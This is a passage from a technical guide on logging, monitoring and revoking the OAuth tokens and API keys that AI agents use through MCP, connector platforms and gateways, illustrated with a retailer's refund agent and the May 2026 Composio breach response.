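Up to three systems record a refund: the program that runs the model, any intermediary, and the application. The route determines what each system can record.

| Route | Trace kept where the model runs | Intermediary's log | Application's audit log |
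|---|---|---|---|
| Direct integration | Everything in the sample record, if the retailer's code writes it | None | The token's owner; the retailer's program and addresses |
| Model provider's connector | Worker, instruction, call, confirmation and response, in the provider's systems | None, unless a separate MCP server handles the call | The worker; the provider's program and addresses |
| Connector platform that hands out tokens | Everything in the sample record, if the retailer's code writes it | Requests for tokens | The token's owner; the retailer's addresses |
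| Connector platform that forwards calls | Worker, instruction, approval, and the call sent to the platform | User, tool and outcome, and perhaps the arguments | The token's owner; the platform's addresses |
| Self-hosted gateway | Instruction and call | Worker, agent, call, policy decision, credential and response | The token's owner; the gateway's addresses |

A reviewer needs both the trace and the application's log, whichever route the retailer chose. The trace is normally the only record that contains the instruction. If a thief copied a token and used it elsewhere, only the application's log is sure to contain the thief's calls.

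Recording whom the agent acted for matters most with a shared service account, because all 40 workers then appear as one caller in the payments service's records. If the retailer loses its own log, it can't tell from those records which worker asked for the refund.

An intermediary can also hide which program made a call. According to Material Security's *The Legacy OAuth Detection Model Doesn't Survive AI Agents*, when a worker connects Claude to Gmail, Google logs an ordinary OAuth authorization with Anthropic as the program. This looks the same as an authorization for any older application that reads mail. Agents that share a connector platform's client ID also look alike, and their calls all arrive from the platform's few addresses. If someone stole the retailer's API key for the platform and used it to issue refunds, those refunds would be hard to tell from the agent's in the payments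 service's log.

However, if every legitimate call comes from the platform's few addresses, a copied token stands out as soon as a thief uses it from any other address.

A direct integration avoids the disguise but spreads the record across several logs. The retailer would have four application logs, each with its own format and retention period, as well as the logs of its own code. Before Kumar and colleagues built their gateway at one company, finding out which user had called which tool on a given day meant comparing incompatible logs from a dozen systems. When a security review later required a record of what every agent had done for every user in the past month, a single query produced it. This is the builders' own account of one review, but the improvement is plausible because every call now passes through one program.

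### Joining the logs

A reviewer who matches separate logs by time will make mistakes. If the retailer issues 500 refunds in a ten-hour day, they average one every 72 seconds, so a one-minute difference between two systems' clocks could easily lead the reviewer to the wrong refund.

A shared identifier is more reliable. The program running the agent creates it when the worker gives her instruction and sends it with every later call, and each system copies it into its log. MCP's July 2026 revision documents an optional field for this, `traceparent`, which uses an existing web standard. The field contains a 32-digit identifier for the whole task and a 16-digit one for the individual step.

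MCP's ordinary request ID can't replace a trace identifier. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires only that the ID differ from those of the sender's other unanswered requests, so the same program can reuse it a minute later and another program can use it at the same time. One refund can also have two request IDs, because a client whose connection breaks has to repeat the call under a new one. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog, the July revision removed the protocol's session ID, so a company that grouped calls by session has to switch to trace identifiers or identifiers of its own.

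The trace identifier usually stops at the payments service, which assigns its own refund number. The retailer's code should save that number, as in the sample record. If the service accepts a note with each refund, the code can put the trace identifier there, so that a reviewer can start from either the retailer's record or the payments service's.

A trace identifier connects records, but any program can copy it, so proof of who acted has to come from the token. After a token exchange, the token names both the worker and the agent, and the retailer's refund server should log both names along with the token's identifier. An outside payments service that issues its own tokens may record only the worker, so the agent's name for those calls comes from the retailer's log.

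Otsuka and colleagues described several gaps in such records in April 2026. Calls to MCP tools end up in separate logs, with no unified trail back to the user's request. A call carries no verifiable reference to the consent or policy decision that permitted it. When one company's agent passes work to another company's, no standard keeps their logs consistent. After three or four such handovers, no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised the final action.

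The retailer can close much of this gap inside its own systems by using trace identifiers and recording the approval and the call together. But it can't do this across companies. If its agent asks a courier's agent to collect the broken kettle, the retailer has to rely on the courier's logs for everything after that.

Otsuka and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee, in which only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility of communication between agents. Organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents, but on average monitored or secured only 47.1% of their deployed agents.

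### What MCP and two business applications record

An MCP request contains only part of what a reviewer needs.

| Item | In a current MCP request |
|---|---|
| Person | No field; the server has to take it from the access token |
| Agent and version | Client name and version, optional and unverified |
| Instruction | No field |
| Tool call and arguments | Both, with the tool's name repeated in a header |
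| Policy decision | No field |
| Approval | No field, unless the server itself asks for confirmation during the call |
| Response | A result or an error under the same request ID |

A server can log the client's name and version, but under the Model Context Protocol it should not base security decisions on them, because the client can send any values. The protocol lets companies add metadata fields under their own prefix, so the retailer could attach an approval number to each refund request. The refund server would have to check that number against the approval system before relying on it.

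The header with the tool's name is new, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the July revision promotes it as a way for gateways to route and authorise calls without reading their contents. A gateway that logs only the headers records that someone called `issue_refund`, but not that the amount was 35 euros. A server's developer can also copy chosen arguments into headers. Copying the order number may be harmless, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) page on tools advises against copying passwords, tokens or personal data, because every intermediary on the network path can see the headers.

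The same page says that clients "should" log tool use for audit, which in a specification means a recommendation, not a requirement. In Model Context Protocol's *2026 MCP Roadmap* (2026), the maintainers listed audit trails among the problems companies run into and expected extensions to solve most of them. The protocol's November 2026 roadmap sets the next release for 30 March 2027 and plans work on agent identity and token exchange, but its deliverables don't include an audit trail. Until that changes, whoever builds the retailer's integration has to design the audit record.

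Salesforce's event logs record data access in detail. Salesforce documents fields for the request, the user, the session, the client's address, the connected program, the number of rows processed, the status code and the time, though the program field can be empty. All events in one transaction share a request ID. A reviewer could use these fields to establish that a token read 10,000 support cases at three in the morning, but none of them contains the worker's instruction or an approval.

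Similarly, according to Material Security, Google's record of a new connection identifies the program and the scopes but does not show whether an agent will use them or for what task.

### Who controls the evidence

On some routes, the company where an incident happened holds the best record of it. For example, Composio's marketing page says its Logs API returns one record for each tool call, including refused ones, with the user, team, tool, action and outcome. An intruder who controlled a platform's systems might be able to alter its logs, and a platform in a dispute with a customer has an interest in what they contain. The retailer should therefore copy the records to its own storage as they appear, rather than request them after a breach.

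The copy needs protection from the retailer's own systems too. The program that writes the log should be able to add records but not change or delete them, and the storage should be in a separate cloud account that the agent's developers can't administer.

A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible. Each record includes a hash of the record before it, so if somebody changes a refund from 350 euros to 35, the hash in the next record no longer matches. Otsuka and colleagues describe a system that uses this method to log changes to language models. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the retailer should save the newest hash somewhere else each day. A hash chain also can't show that a call was never logged.

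Logs may not be kept as long as an investigation needs. The log service RunReveal can import Salesforce events from at most the past 30 days, according to its *Salesforce Event Logs*. In the Context.ai and Vercel case, about two months passed between the first infection and the disclosure. A company that began importing its logs through such a service on the day of the disclosure would have missed the first month.

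Detailed application logs can also cost extra. According to an older edition of Salesforce's developer reference, the normal price covers login and logout events, but customers must buy the other types. Panther's *Salesforce Event Monitoring*, a guide from another log service, says that customers may need an additional licence and that hourly collection costs more than daily. Storage is cheap by comparison, because if the agent makes 3,000 calls a day and each record takes two kilobytes, a year of records takes up only about 2.2 gigabytes.

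Prompts and responses are harder to store safely because they contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. After a year, a full log could amount to a second customer database with weaker protection than the original. Otsuka and colleagues write that investigators need to link events across agents and over time, while privacy requires keeping them unlinked, and that no current framework resolves this conflict.

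The retailer can reduce the problem by keeping two logs. The main log would contain customer, order and ticket numbers, the policy decision and the outcome, and the retailer might keep it for two years. The second would hold the full text of prompts and responses for 90 days, and only a few people would have access to it. The worker's instruction may also need to go in the second log if she tends to type customers' details into it. If the hash chain includes only a fingerprint of each text, the retailer can delete the text on time without breaking the chain. Composio has a per-project setting that excludes call contents from its logs, but a business that uses it must record refund amounts elsewhere.

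### Rules for noticing misuse

In an article for The Hacker News, Material Security recommends watching connected programs for sudden increases in data access, queries for unusual types of data and activity at unexpected hours. The article gives no thresholds, so those below are starting values for the retailer, based on 500 tickets in a ten-hour day.

| Event | Threshold for an alarm | Log needed |
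|---|---|---|
| The agent reads customer records | More than 100 in an hour, or more than 20 in one request | Application's |
| A call in the application's log has no match in the retailer's own log | One | Both |
| A call comes from an address not on the list for that route | One | Application's |
| Somebody uses a worker's token between 20:00 and 07:00 | One call | Application's |
| Somebody uses the overnight refund account outside its scheduled hour | One call | Application's |
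| The rules refuse calls from one worker's agent | More than ten in an hour | Gateway's, platform's or retailer's |
| One card receives several refunds | The third in 30 days | Payments service's |
| A new program connects, or an existing one gets a wider scope | One | Application's |

The agent should read about 50 customer records an hour, one for each ticket, so the first threshold is twice that, or 100 records an hour. If the application limits the agent to 10 records a minute, a thief reading at full speed would reach the threshold in ten minutes, after reading less than 0.2% of the database.

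The rule has to count records rather than requests, because 30 requests could copy the whole database and the agent makes more than that in a normal hour. Salesforce counts the rows processed, which makes such a rule possible.

A thief could stay below the threshold by taking fewer than 50 records an hour on top of the agent's own. Copying the database would then take at least 50 days of continuous reading, and the rule on working hours would flag it on the first night. If the thief were using a copied token, the rule on unmatched calls would flag the first request, because the retailer's log would have no record of it. That rule is the most useful in the table, but it works only if the retailer has joined its logs.

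An alert based on a log can't go off until the log arrives. RunReveal collects Salesforce events once a day by default and recommends this over hourly collection, to avoid missing events that arrive late. Without the limit of 10 records a minute, either log would arrive too late to stop a thief. With the limit, a thief could take nearly a quarter of the database before a daily log arrived, compared with about 1% before an hourly one.

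The list of allowed addresses is short for a direct integration or a gateway. A platform or model provider may change its addresses, so the retailer needs the provider's current list to avoid false alarms. Before turning on the alarms, the retailer should run the rules silently for two weeks and adjust the thresholds to its real traffic. Somebody also has to receive the alarms, or the retailer may notice a theft only after the copying has ended, as WorkOS did.

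Many companies may not be monitoring their connections at all, but the figure most often quoted for this is weak. According to the Hacker News article, 45% of organisations are "doing nothing to monitor OAuth grants at scale" (a grant is the permission a user gives a program). *Automating OAuth Grant Management* (Hutchinson, 2026), the survey's original report, gives the sample as 45 security leaders, so the 45% is about 20 people. Even if the 45 leaders were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%, and Hutchinson doesn't explain how Material Security chose them.

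The original also describes the 45% more mildly, as "neglecting OAuth app governance", which could include companies that collect the logs but have no process for acting on them. Another 33% used manual processes. Of the respondents who already had a tool, 67% still reported elevated concern. Hutchinson takes this as a sign that existing tools don't solve the problem, but it could equally mean that worried companies are more likely to buy tools. Material Security sells a product that monitors and revokes OAuth grants.

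### Tracing ten changed records

The retailer can test its logs by trying to trace each change in ten customer records to a person and an instruction. The reviewer should pick the changed records at random from the customer database's own history for the past month, because a sample from the agent's log would omit any changes that bypassed that log.

For each change, the reviewer would:

1. note the time, the account, the program and the old and new values in the database's history
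2. find the matching record in the retailer's log by its trace identifier or the database's request ID
3. identify the worker, and the agent and version if one was involved
4. read the worker's instruction and the ticket, and check that they called for this change
5. find the policy decision and, for a new email or delivery address, the approval

Workers will have made some of the ten changes by hand. The reviewer should be able to show this from the program's name or the worker's session, rather than assume it because the agent's log has no entry.

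One untraceable change is enough to justify an investigation. If a fifth of all changes were untraceable, a sample of ten would include at least one 89% of the time. Successfully tracing all ten is less conclusive, since that result is consistent with up to 26% of changes being untraceable. The retailer should repeat the test every few months with new records, and at least once with a reviewer who has no help from the integration's developers.

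## Revoking access after a breach or when leaving a platform

If an alarm shows that someone else is using the retailer's mail token, the retailer has to make the mail service stop accepting it. The thief's copy may still work after a worker disconnects the mail service in a platform's settings or changes her password.

### Deleting, changing a password and revoking

Deleting a connection stops the platform from using its own copy of the token, but the application isn't notified and keeps accepting any other copy. On 12 May, nine days before the company's breach, Composio's *Changelog* (2026) introduced a separate command for revoking tokens. In the same entry, Composio warned that deleting a connection, or even a whole project, could leave its tokens valid at the application, and told customers to revoke tokens before deleting. The order matters because a revocation request normally has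 to contain the token.

The effect of changing a password depends on the application. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, a password change revokes access and refresh tokens that cover mail, with a few exceptions such as programs built with Google's Apps Script tool. Nylas' *Why do Google accounts with calendar scopes aren't turning invalid* explains that a token covering only the calendar stays valid.

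Disabling the worker's account doesn't always end access immediately either. When an administrator disables an account in Microsoft's sign-in system and revokes its refresh tokens, the worker's programs can't get new access tokens, but existing ones work until they expire, after an hour by default. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) explains that this happens because the application reads the lifetime and permissions from the signed token and doesn't check with the sign-in system again.

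Microsoft's remedy is continuous access evaluation, which lets supported applications reject tokens almost immediately after an event such as an account being disabled. Programs that support it get tokens that last up to 28 hours, while others get one-hour tokens. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses an August post on using the feature for service principals, the identities that unattended programs use in Microsoft's systems.

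| Act | What it stops | What a thief may still be able to use |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the connection in the platform | The platform's use of its copy | Both tokens |
| Change the worker's password | Sign-ins with the old password; at Google, also tokens that cover mail | Tokens for other services, and API keys |
| Disable the worker's account | New tokens for that worker | An access token, until it expires |
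| Revoke the refresh token | New access tokens from that refresh token | An access token, at some applications |
| Cancel an API key at the application | All use of that key | Any other key the thief created |

Even an hour of remaining access is enough to copy the retailer's whole customer database, unless the application limits how fast the token's holder can read it.

### What OAuth token revocation does

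The standard method is RFC 7009, which Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013) set out in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*. It works as follows:

1. The client sends the token to the authorization server's revocation address, with its own client credentials.
2. The server checks those credentials and whether it issued the token to this client.
3. The server cancels the token. Depending on its policy, it may also cancel related tokens and the user's approval.
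4. The server replies with the status code 200.

The standard requires servers to let clients revoke refresh tokens but only recommends this for access tokens. Lodderstedt and colleagues designed revocation for cleanup, such as after a user uninstalls a program, and they write that it is not in general a defence against token theft.

Only the client that received a token can revoke it this way. If a platform obtained the retailer's tokens with its own client, the retailer has to ask the platform to revoke them or use the application's administration screen. A reply with code 200 doesn't prove that a token was revoked, because the server sends the same code for an invalid token. If a developer accidentally cuts off the token's last character, the server still returns 200 and the real token keeps working. The retailer should therefore try the old token against the application and check that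 it fails.

Some applications offer more than the standard and others less. Since March 2026, GitHub (2026) has let anyone who finds a leaked GitHub OAuth token submit it for revocation without signing in. HubSpot lets a program delete a refresh token, but this leaves the access tokens valid and the program installed. An older edition of Salesforce's *Manage Current OAuth Connected App Sessions* describes a "Block" button, which ends every user's session with a program and prevents new ones. This kind of control is the most useful to a platform's customer, because an administrator can use it without having the tokens.

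### Composio's response, 21 to 27 May 2026

Composio kept a dated list of updates after its breach. The list labels the times "PST", but its conversion to UTC shows that they are in Pacific daylight time.

| Pacific time | Update |
|---|---|
| 21 May, 11:45 | Start of the list |
| 21 May, 15:50 | Clearer list of compromised connectors |
| 23 May, 05:00 | Warning that customers' API keys for the platform may have leaked |
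| 23 May, 06:50 | Revocation of keys that the attacker may have taken |
| 23 May, 13:19 | Advice on revoking all connected accounts |
| 23 May, 23:00 | Start of the deletion of all keys created before 23:00 on 22 May |
| 24 May, 02:51 | Revocation status for each connector |
| 25 May, 04:30 | Changes to disguise the source code, after the theft of an internal GitHub token |
| 25 May, 18:10 | Warning to outside application makers |
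| 27 May, 17:26 | Instructions for reconnecting users |

The advice to revoke everything came almost 50 hours after the first entry. A customer who acted only on the early list of connectors could have left other tokens valid for two days.

Composio revoked tokens across about 100 toolkits, its name for connectors, but could not revoke "under 5%" of connections. Google, for instance, refused to revoke tokens for programs that a Workspace administrator had approved and for OAuth clients that had been disabled or deleted, although the tokens still worked. Composio doesn't say which total the percentage refers to. If it refers to all of the roughly 1.7 million connections, up to 85,000 were left for others to handle.

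API keys were harder to revoke because Composio could cancel them at only six companies, including Vercel and Cloudflare. For most others, the end user had to sign in to the application and replace the key. Composio had no direct way to contact many of these users, so it asked more than 50 application makers to find and cancel exposed credentials.

The response also interrupted customers' services. Customers had at most 18 hours between the first warning about their platform keys and the mass deletion. In central Europe, the warning came at 2 p.m. on Saturday 23 May, and the deletion began at 8 a.m. on Sunday. Composio acknowledged that its earlier revocation of the 5,241 keys in the exposed cache may also have caused downtime.

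Customers could then have trouble even with a valid key. Composio had restricted existing keys to the network addresses each customer had used in the two weeks before the breach, so a call from a new address failed with a 403 error. It also took its dashboard offline for a time while it changed the sign-in code, so customers lost one of the places where they could check which connections it had revoked. Since Composio couldn't tell which keys the attacker had taken, deleting all of them was defensible, but it caused more disruption for customers that had never practised replacing their keys.

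### What two customers learned and did

Hyperagent learned late on 21 May that the breach affected a small number of its users' GitHub tokens, and it notified those users on 22 May. The next day, its own investigation found unusual activity in its Composio account, and Composio could no longer rule out the theft of other tokens. Hyperagent therefore disabled every integration that ran through Composio. On 24 May it gave users a page listing their old connections, with each one's credential type and current status. It also checked independently that Composio's revocations had worked.

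Hyperagent told its users that disconnecting an account on that page would not revoke access at the application. They also had to remove Composio from each application's list of connected programs and replace any API key they had entered. Composio's list of revoked keys included Vercel's, but two and a half hours after the time Composio gave for that list, Hyperagent named Vercel among the services whose keys neither company could cancel. A user who saw both notices would have been right to replace the Vercel key anyway.

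Hatz AI, another agent service, used Composio for some trial integrations. According to its *Composio Tool Deprecation*, Hatz received the security bulletin on 23 May, two days after Composio's first entry, and Composio at first indicated that the breach had not affected Hatz. Late that day, Composio advised all customers to replace their keys and reset every connection. Hatz disabled the integrations and revoked its users' credentials "where possible".

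Hatz then published replacements for 14 integrations. Eight were official servers or integrations, such as Salesforce's and Slack's own MCP servers. The other six, including Gmail and Google Calendar, had no official replacement, and Hatz suggested users might reach them through Zapier or Make, which are also intermediaries.

Mintlify, which hosts software documentation, connected to GitHub and GitLab itself and used Composio only for other connections, so the breach didn't expose Mintlify's tokens of the type that made up most of the theft (Mintlify, 2026). According to Pingoru's *Mintlify incident* (2026), Mintlify issued its first notice at 11:32 Pacific time on 23 May. Just over two hours later, Mintlify reported that it had disabled the affected features and "attempted" to revoke its customers' credentials.

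### The order of work on each route

The same six steps apply on every route, but different people have to carry them out.

| Step | Direct integration | Model provider's connector | Connector platform | Self-hosted gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop the agent | Retailer's developers | Administrator of the AI assistant | Retailer's developers, who also cancel their platform key | Gateway's operators |
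| 2. Block the OAuth client or disable the key | Application's administrator | Application's administrator | Application's administrator | Application's administrator |
| 3. Revoke refresh tokens | Retailer's code | Provider, or the worker in the application's settings | Platform, or the worker in the application's settings | Gateway |
| 4. Replace API keys | Application's administrator and the retailer's developers | Application's administrator and whoever entered the key | Whoever created the key at the application | Application's administrator and the gateway's operators |
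| 5. Search the application's logs | Application's administrator | Application's administrator | Application's administrator, with attacker addresses from the platform | Application's administrator |
| 6. Reconnect with narrower access | Developers and workers | Assistant's administrator and workers | Developers and workers | Gateway's operators and workers |

Stopping the agent first prevents it from requesting new tokens and from failing halfway through a task, though it doesn't stop a thief who already has its tokens. Blocking the compromised client next prevents an employee from reconnecting it while others are still revoking its tokens.

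The retailer should block the client in the application's settings rather than delete its registration, because Google may refuse to revoke the tokens once the registration is deleted. If the platform shares one client among its customers, an administrator can block it only within the retailer's own accounts. The client's owner may be able to revoke access more widely. For example, Vultr's *How to Revoke All User Authorizations for Your OAuth Application* describes how the owner can cancel every user's tokens at once.

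After the OpenCode breach, Infosecurity Magazine reported advice to create a new API key before cancelling the old one, update every system that uses the old key, and then confirm that it fails. This avoids an outage but leaves the thief with a working key in the meantime. If the retailer suspects that someone has stolen its payments key, it should disable the key first. For each hour without the agent, staff would have to process about 50 refunds by hand. At three minutes each, that is two and a half hours of work, which costs far less than the 70,000 euros a thief could refund.

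The search should start from the earliest possible date of the theft, which may be before the first date the supplier gives. It should also look for keys, mail-forwarding rules and user accounts that the thief created, because revoking the stolen token doesn't remove them. Workers should reconnect the agent only after this search, with narrower scopes that cover only what it needs.

### A rehearsal for the retailer

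The retailer can practise revoking access by pretending that everything in one token store has leaked. An hour is a reasonable target for four applications. According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*, that larger company took just under two hours from declaring an incident to suspend or replace all credentials it knew to be affected, and three and a half hours to suspend all its GitHub applications. It had already taken nine hours to confirm the compromise after learning of the attacker's claim. The retailer should therefore allow its on-call developer to stop the agent on suspicion alone.

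Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) cites a case from Google in which attackers went from one compromised account to deep system access in 15 minutes. The steps that limit refunds and fraudulent mail should therefore have early deadlines.

| Minutes after the alarm | Task | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Stop the agent and the overnight job | No new calls in the retailer's log |
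| 15 | Block the client or disable the key, starting with payments and mail | A test user can't connect, and the old key fails |
| 30 | Revoke the refresh tokens | A test user's saved refresh token fails |
| 45 | Install new API keys | A test call with each new key succeeds |
| 60 | List everything that still works and who must end it | A name beside each entry |

Before the rehearsal, the tester saves an access token and a refresh token from a test account, if the route allows it. Afterwards, the tester tries the access token every few minutes to see how long each application takes to reject it. The blocks interrupt real work, so a quiet Sunday morning is a good time for the rehearsal. Holding it then also tests whether anyone answers the phone at that hour.

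The retailer also needs a list of the connections that nobody can revoke centrally. On Composio, it can start the list by revoking test connections. According to Composio's *Revoke a connected account at the provider*, the command returns an error 400 if the connector doesn't support revocation. A successful reply can still mean that only one of the two tokens was revoked, so the tester has to check the reply's list of revoked tokens. The retailer's list might contain these entries.

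| Connection | What central revocation leaves | Who finishes the job |
|---|---|---|
| API key that a worker entered in the platform | The key, at most applications | The worker, or the application's administrator |
| Google program that an administrator approved for the company | Its tokens | Google Workspace administrator, who removes the program |
| Excel Online | The access token, which nobody can revoke according to Okta's *Revoke Token* | Nobody; the retailer waits for it to expire |
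| HubSpot | Access tokens and the installed program | HubSpot administrator, who uninstalls the program and tests an old token |
| Connection that an employee made alone | Everything, if the retailer doesn't know about it | The application's administrator, after finding it in the list of connected programs |

Each entry needs a deputy as well, since the only person who can cancel the payments key may be on holiday.

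### Leaving without a breach

A planned departure takes the same steps as a breach response but is less urgent, so companies tend to leave it unfinished. Klue's disused credential dated from 2022, according to Help Net Security's *LastPass customer data exposed through Klue supply chain attack* (2026), so it had remained in place for years after it was needed. Google automatically cancels a refresh token after six months without use, according to Nango's *Google OAuth invalid grant*, but a forgotten pilot that still copies data every night keeps its token in use. The retailer should give every pilot an owner and an end date, and revoke its tokens on that date unless the owner renews the pilot.

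Whether workers must approve their connections again on a new platform depends on who registered the OAuth client. Scalekit, a competitor of Composio, tells customers they can't bring their Composio tokens with them, because a refresh token works only with the client that obtained it. If the retailer registered its own client, it may be able to move the client and its tokens. Apideck's *Migrating Integrations* describes importing existing tokens without new consent, and Rutter begins such a move by retrieving the access token and client secret from the old platform. This requires the old platform to release these credentials. Composio has withheld access tokens in its interface since its breach, which makes the platform harder to leave.

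Moving tokens also leaves the old platform with working copies. Revoking those copies could cut off the new platform too, because the application may cancel the worker's whole approval. The retailer can instead replace the client secret after the move, which stops the old platform from renewing access wherever the application requires the secret. For 160 connections, asking workers to approve access again is simpler. Each of the 40 workers would spend eight minutes on it, at two minutes for each of their four connections. A software firm with thousands of customers has more reason to move the tokens, since some customers would never reconnect.

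A message that the connection is gone is not enough to prove deletion. Composio's *Delete a connected account* describes a "soft" delete, which marks the connection as deleted but keeps the record for audit. Customers can now choose to revoke the credentials at the same time, but this runs as a background job and they still have to check the result. The retailer can itself confirm that each application no longer lists the platform and that old keys fail. For copies in caches, logs and backups, it has to rely on a written statement from the platform with a deletion date for each.

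The contract should settle these points before the retailer connects anything. NHI Mgmt Group, drawing on a security vendor's analysis, recommends that a platform be able to revoke access for one customer, one tool or the whole store in a single operation. Hyperagent's and Hatz's experiences suggest some further terms, with time limits that the retailer can adjust:

- The platform notifies every customer within 24 hours of suspecting a theft from its token store, including customers it believes are unaffected, through a phone number that someone answers at weekends.
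- The notice lists the retailer's connections, the type of credential in each, the possible period of exposure and the attacker's known addresses.
- On request, the platform revokes all the retailer's tokens within an hour and names each one it couldn't revoke.
- The platform gives 24 hours' warning before it cancels the retailer's platform keys, unless it has evidence that someone has stolen them.
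- When the contract ends, the platform hands over the connection list and call logs before it deletes anything, and it still has to report any earlier theft that it discovers later.
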